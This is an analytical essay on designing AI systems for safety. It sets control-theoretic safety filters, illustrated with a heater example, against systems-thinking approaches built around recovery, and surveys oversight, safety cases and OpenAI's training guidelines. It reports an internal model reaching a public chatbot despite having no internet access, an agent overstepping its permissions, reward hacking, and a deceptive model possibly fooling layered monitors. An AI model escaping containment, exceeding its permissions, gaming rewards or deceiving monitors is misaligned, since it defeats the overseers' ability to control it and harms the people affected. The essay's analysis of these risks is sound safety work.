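The press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how far it fell short of the standard. The failure rate a company can accept also depends on how much harm a failure does. An agent that oversteps its permission once in 10,000 tasks might be tolerable if the usual result is an unwanted calendar entry, but not if one of those lapses could be an attack on someone's software. The average is the wrong measure for failures of that kind.

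In a separate incident on 20 September, according to Mint, an internal OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to have no internet access. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

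## What the dispute implies for designing AI systems

An alarm after 15 minutes does little good if the training run still continues for hours. Engineers who think of control as staying within limits would put a device between the agent and the world to stop bad actions before they take effect. Those who think complex systems can only be steered expect some bad actions to get through, so they would design the system so that people can recover from them.

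### A filter on the heater

A *safety filter* checks each action a controller outputs. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Because the filter guarantees safety, the controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands.

The filter needs a measure of how close the system is to trouble. Engineers use a *control barrier function*, b, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows an input only if

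db/dt ≥ −γb,

where γ is a rate constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary b is large, so the system may approach quickly. On the boundary b is zero and may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's test again. If b always falls as fast as the rule allows, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

In the well-insulated room with the dial heater, let the floor be 18 °C, so that b = T − 18. The condition becomes

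−0.1 (T − D) + h ≥ −γ (T − 18).

Suppose the room is at 18.5 °C, the outdoor temperature is 0 °C and γ is 1 per hour. The left side is −1.85 + h and the right side is −0.5, so the heating h must be at least 1.35 degrees an hour. The filter would raise a request for 1.0 to 1.35 and leave a request for 2.0 unchanged.

The rate constant determines how early the filter intervenes. The table gives the least heating it allows when it is 0 °C outdoors.

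| Room temperature | γ = 0.2 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 °C | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 18.5 °C | 1.75 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 19 °C | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

With γ at 5, the occupants can do as they like until the room is within about 0.4 °C of the minimum temperature, but then the heater has to respond at once. With γ at 0.2, the filter overrides their choices even at 20 °C.

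The filter also interferes more when information is missing. If the designer knows only that it is no colder than −7 °C outdoors, the filter requires 2.05 at 18.5 °C instead of 1.35. The function b also has to describe the safe set, not just the allowed set. Otherwise, on a night at −10 °C, the filter with γ at 1 requires full heat once the room has cooled to about 18.3 °C, and the room still drops below 18 °C an hour later.

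A language model writes one token at a time, so the rule would limit how much of the remaining margin each token may use up. If a scoring program gives the text so far a margin of 0.4, and each token may use up at most a quarter of what remains, the filter removes every candidate token that would leave less than 0.3. The model picks from the rest, if any are left.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) analyzes a related design theoretically. One controller adjusts a model's weights during training. A second, a safety layer, estimates a score of the output, such as its toxicity, and slightly edits the numbers from which the model picks its next token. The design penalizes larger edits more, so the layer changes these numbers only as much as needed. If the score is a known linear function of the model's weights plus random noise, standard theory gives the best possible estimator and controller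 for the pair.

This layer holds the score near a target, which is different from holding it below a limit. Perrier's example of a target is a toxicity score no higher than some threshold. But if the target is set at the threshold and errors are equally likely in both directions, half the outputs will exceed it. To reduce that to one output in a thousand, the target has to be about three standard deviations lower, and with noise of this kind no target brings the rate to zero. A real model's toxicity is also not a known weighted sum of its billions of weights. The example is useful mainly for showing which assumptions a guarantee would need.

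### Limits that nobody wrote down

The barrier function for the room takes one line because someone had already chosen 18 °C as the limit. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that control needs either limits defined beforehand or a person who can judge each case as it arises. Engineers routinely define complete limits for a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Defining complete limits is much harder for a system whose range of actions is open-ended.

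On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank". Many people thought the promotion's slogan mocked the country's democracy movement. A boycott followed and the chief executive lost his job. According to Chin and colleagues, an internal investigation found that someone had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people were involved in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the offending line afterwards.

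A filter for toxic language would probably have passed the slogan, because its words are harmless on most days of the year. Chin and colleagues point out that employers rarely have to spell out "don't embarrass the company", because human staff already know what would embarrass it. Whoever writes the allowed set for a machine has to supply that knowledge, but can't list every anniversary or pun that might cause embarrassment.

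Written limits also go out of date. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This fallback works well when an adult is inside, but poorly if the owner starts using the car to deliver parcels or carry children.

Another worry is *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A system that optimises against a written limit will tend to find whatever the limit missed. Perrier replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, and that control theory has tools for planning against the worst case. The first point is fair, but the tools help only if someone can say how wrong the written limit might be, and nobody could have said that for the slogan.

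### Ten layers of control

Perrier's larger proposal, the *Alignment Control Stack*, is a ten-layer map of the places where people can measure and control an AI system.

| Layers | What they contain | An example of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Hardware, system software, AI frameworks, model architecture | Limiting how much computing power a job can use |
| 5–7 | Training, behaviour, internal workings | Changing a model's activations |
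| 8–10 | Values and safety, interaction between AI systems, society | Setting rules for how agents may communicate |

Each layer affects the one above. Poor training data in layer 5 can cause a good output filter in layer 6 to fail, and a harm discovered in layer 10 may require new training data. Perrier wants engineers to specify, for each layer, what the next one can rely on, such as a set of states that the layer will never leave or a probability that it stays within bounds. The designer of an output filter could then work from the specified bounds on training without studying the training itself.

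The system's overall guarantee depends on every layer meeting its own bound. If each of ten layers meets its stated bound 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten do so at once could be as low as 90 per cent. This is a reason to write the bounds down, because an engineer who sees only one layer would never notice the combined chance of failure.

Perrier also considers AI systems that affect each other, perhaps built by rival companies. Game theory can predict where they settle if none can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A designer who dislikes that outcome can change the rewards, the channels of communication or the permitted actions. Systems thinkers would call most of this steering.

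Perrier anticipates the critics' main objection, that a model with billions of parameters and emergent behaviour is too complex for control theory. He replies that control theory includes methods for uncertain and partly known systems, and that rough models can still give useful bounds. Such methods do exist, but the paper's worked example is linear and has only two layers, so it doesn't establish that they can handle a leading language model. The stack could be useful now for finding out which team is relying on which untested assumption.

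### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood think laws and company policies confuse control with oversight. They use *control* to mean preventing a failure before or during operation, for example with sandboxes and shutdown procedures. *Oversight*, such as audits and liability for damage, either happens afterwards or is part of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them.

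Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control in time. At OpenAI on 20 September, it took hours for oversight to lead to control. Manheim and Homewood call this kind of problem a speed mismatch, in which harm can arrive faster than people can understand it and react. Putting a person in the loop doesn't solve it if that person has seconds to approve something that takes an hour to understand. They give the example of code written by a language model, which people can test but can't meaningfully supervise by watching the changes scroll past in real time.

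One simple measure has been suggested for cases where nothing better exists: multiply the share of risks that supervision covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures it repairs. A team with respectable-looking rates of 90, 80 and 50 per cent deals with only 36 per cent of its problems.

Their *maturity model*, adapted from one by Microsoft, grades how well an organisation supervises its AI systems.

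| Level | What the organisation does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Leaves risks undefined or its methods unmeasured, and publishes nothing about them |
| 2 | Publicises some safeguards, but misses key risks |
| 3 | Matches risks to methods correctly and in public, but doesn't monitor all the important ones |
| 4 | Adds suitable safeguards and documents them, but only for some stages of development or without continuous monitoring |
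| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those found in similar systems, documents this before even internal use, and watches for new ones |

The model measures the organisation's work rather than the result, so a level 5 company could still build a system that no known method can supervise. Manheim and Homewood say such systems may exist, but they are hopeful about well-understood systems with a narrow job.

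### Designing for recovery

The critics' premises also lead to rules for builders. If every model of a system leaves something out, builders should take reversible steps and keep capacity in reserve. If effects arrive late, builders should measure often and correct gently, as Meadows advised. If people or agents adapt to rules, builders should consider what each gains by behaving well. And because one failure can cause another, as on the Spanish grid, builders should keep the parts loosely coupled.

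Some of these rules, such as loosening connections and keeping spare capacity, can be quantified. Suppose each failed component causes 0.9 others to fail on average. A single fault then leads to an average of ten failures, including the first. Loosening the connections until each failure causes only 0.5 others reduces that average to two. At 1 or above, the average is limited only by the number of components. For spare capacity, suppose ten servers each run at 90 per cent of capacity. The group can lose one server, which leaves the other nine full. At 70 per cent, it can lose three.

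AI services are becoming more tightly coupled in this sense. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. One fault could therefore reach thousands of firms on the same day. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those bank regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. The regulators sort the most important banks into five bands with rising capital requirements, and keep the top band empty to deter banks from growing into it.

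For organisations, they recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, much as an employer promotes staff, and demoting a system once it does worse than what it replaced. The payments company Klarna moved faster. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But service on unusual cases got worse, and Klarna, which had cut back on hiring, had to recruit people again.

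A step is reversible only while someone can still do the work the old way. Chin and colleagues report trials in which people who practised fractions with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning, solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. A fallback plan therefore has to include practice without AI, which costs money even in years when the plan isn't needed.

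They also recommend that companies let AI set everyday operational goals, where mistakes show quickly, but use it only as an adviser on strategy, where a bad choice may take years to show. Individuals should set aside time without AI to check whether their goals are still their own, and governments could teach this through campaigns like the one that taught Australians to avoid sunburn. Recommendation systems that are changing someone's views very fast should slow down. All these recommendations aim to make failures recoverable, since nobody can eliminate them all. In terms of attractors, a failure is recoverable if it leaves the system in the basin it started in.

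### Rewards in place of instructions

meanderingmoose (2020), in *Emergence and Control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the case for relying on incentives. Anyone can create a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river. Making the whirlpool behave in a particular way is much harder, because it depends on the shape of the rock, the depth of the water and much else. The essay argues that intelligence is like this too. Engineers will learn how to connect artificial neurons so that intelligence emerges before they understand how the result represents an idea such as "harm". They won't be able to write "do no harm" into it, because the representations will be obscure and will change as the system learns. People will have to govern such machines indirectly, with rewards and punishments, as the law governs people.

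The essay was right to predict a gap between making a system and understanding it. But it also claims that partial control is as hard as total control, so keeping a whirlpool 3 cm wide would require a complete mathematical model of it. Someone with a ruler and a sluice gate upstream might manage without one, as a thermostat regulates temperature without a complete model of the room. Activation steering has also since given engineers a direct, though imprecise, way to alter an AI model's internal representations.

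Incentives can fail too. Developers already train models with rewards, and models often find unintended ways to collect them, which is called *reward hacking*. A reward is a written specification, so it can have the same gaps as a written limit. The law copes with gaps partly because judges can interpret it and most citizens roughly agree with its aims. There is no guarantee that anyone will interpret an AI's specification in this way, or that the AI will share its aims.

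### Where the two programmes meet

Both programmes would usually have engineers measure often, act early and leave a margin. The choice of γ shows how closely the two can agree. A low value keeps the room well above its floor, which is what a systems thinker means by spare capacity. A high value lets the occupants use almost the whole band and relies on the heater to respond in time. An engineer who trusts her model will be tempted to choose a high value, because a margin leaves part of the band unused.

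A filter partly meets Holling and Meffe's objection to suppressing natural variation, because it intervenes only when the system nears the boundary.

The two views lead to different orders of work. A designer who wants a guarantee that the system will stay within its limits has to finish the specification before switching it on, while one who expects the specification to be wrong will want to switch on a small version early and learn from what goes wrong. The second approach costs less and finds limits nobody would have thought of, but it only works if the mistakes are survivable. It is clearly the better choice for a customer-service assistant, but an agent that could attack other people's computers needs some limits that hold from the first run.

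### Choosing what to build

Some people think the most important decision is whether to build a particular system at all, which comes before any decision about how to control it. Manheim and Homewood say that supervision can't settle this question, and they cite a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which argues that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Not building the system is the only option for anyone who believes, with Ellen and Landry, that the safe region Petillo describes is empty. But engineers also routinely choose designs that they can control. A designer who can't find a controller for an unstable aeroplane can move the wings, and the defenders of provable AI similarly propose building only programs that people can check.

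OpenAI has accepted a version of this. In a blog post on self-improving AI, it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A later proposal from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

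Such a limit needs a measure. OpenAI favours combining *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

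### What a safety case has to show

The *safety case* lies between proof and trial and error. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people. They suit both programmes because they can include a theorem, a test result and a plan for what to do if both turn out to be wrong.

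One proposal for AI comes close to the bounded-set definition. *Debate* is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers more easily. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer using it would have to defend:

1. Training has come close to a state in which none of the competing systems could do better by changing its strategy.
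2. In that state, the system makes mistakes in at most a stated fraction of cases.
3. While the system is in use and still learning, its error rate doesn't drift past a second stated limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day with an error rate of one in a thousand makes about ten errors a day, so the developer has to show that no combination of ten errors would cause a disaster. This is much easier to show for an agent that summarises research papers than for one that administers a bank's computers.

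On 28 September 2026, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any *reinforcement learning* run (training that uses rewards) on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which is also the systems thinkers' premise.

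The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for under three headings:

- **Alignment training.** The developer should avoid rewarding reward hacks, clean the training data by machine and by hand, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run.
- **Containment.** The developer should use its own models to attack its sandboxes and every service a model could reach, and close the gaps they find. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.
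- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and pause the run before it does harm.

Because a model can adapt to how it is graded, the automated graders that assign rewards in training should not be given its step-by-step reasoning. If they were, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and people who check the reasoning for warning signs would learn less from it.

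The operational guidelines deal with people. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge should answer for the safety case and the handling of any incident, an indirect incentive of the kind the critics favour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this automatic pause turns oversight into control, and it is aimed at delays like the one on 20 September.

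The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so by themselves they would take a company no higher than level 4 of the maturity model. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), extended the approach to internal and public use, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and relies on four layers of protection. Unlike the layers in Perrier's chain, these back each other up, so others can limit the harm if one fails. If each missed one dangerous action in ten, and their failures were independent, one in 10,000 would get past all four. But a model that is good at deception might both fool the monitors and look well aligned, in which case the layers would fail together.

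The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI does so, because the managers with vetoes work for the company and the committee that oversees its safety decisions belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Manheim and Homewood argue that developers can't decide alone what counts as sufficient supervision, and that without published or externally reviewed evidence, nobody can tell a real safeguard from one that exists for show.
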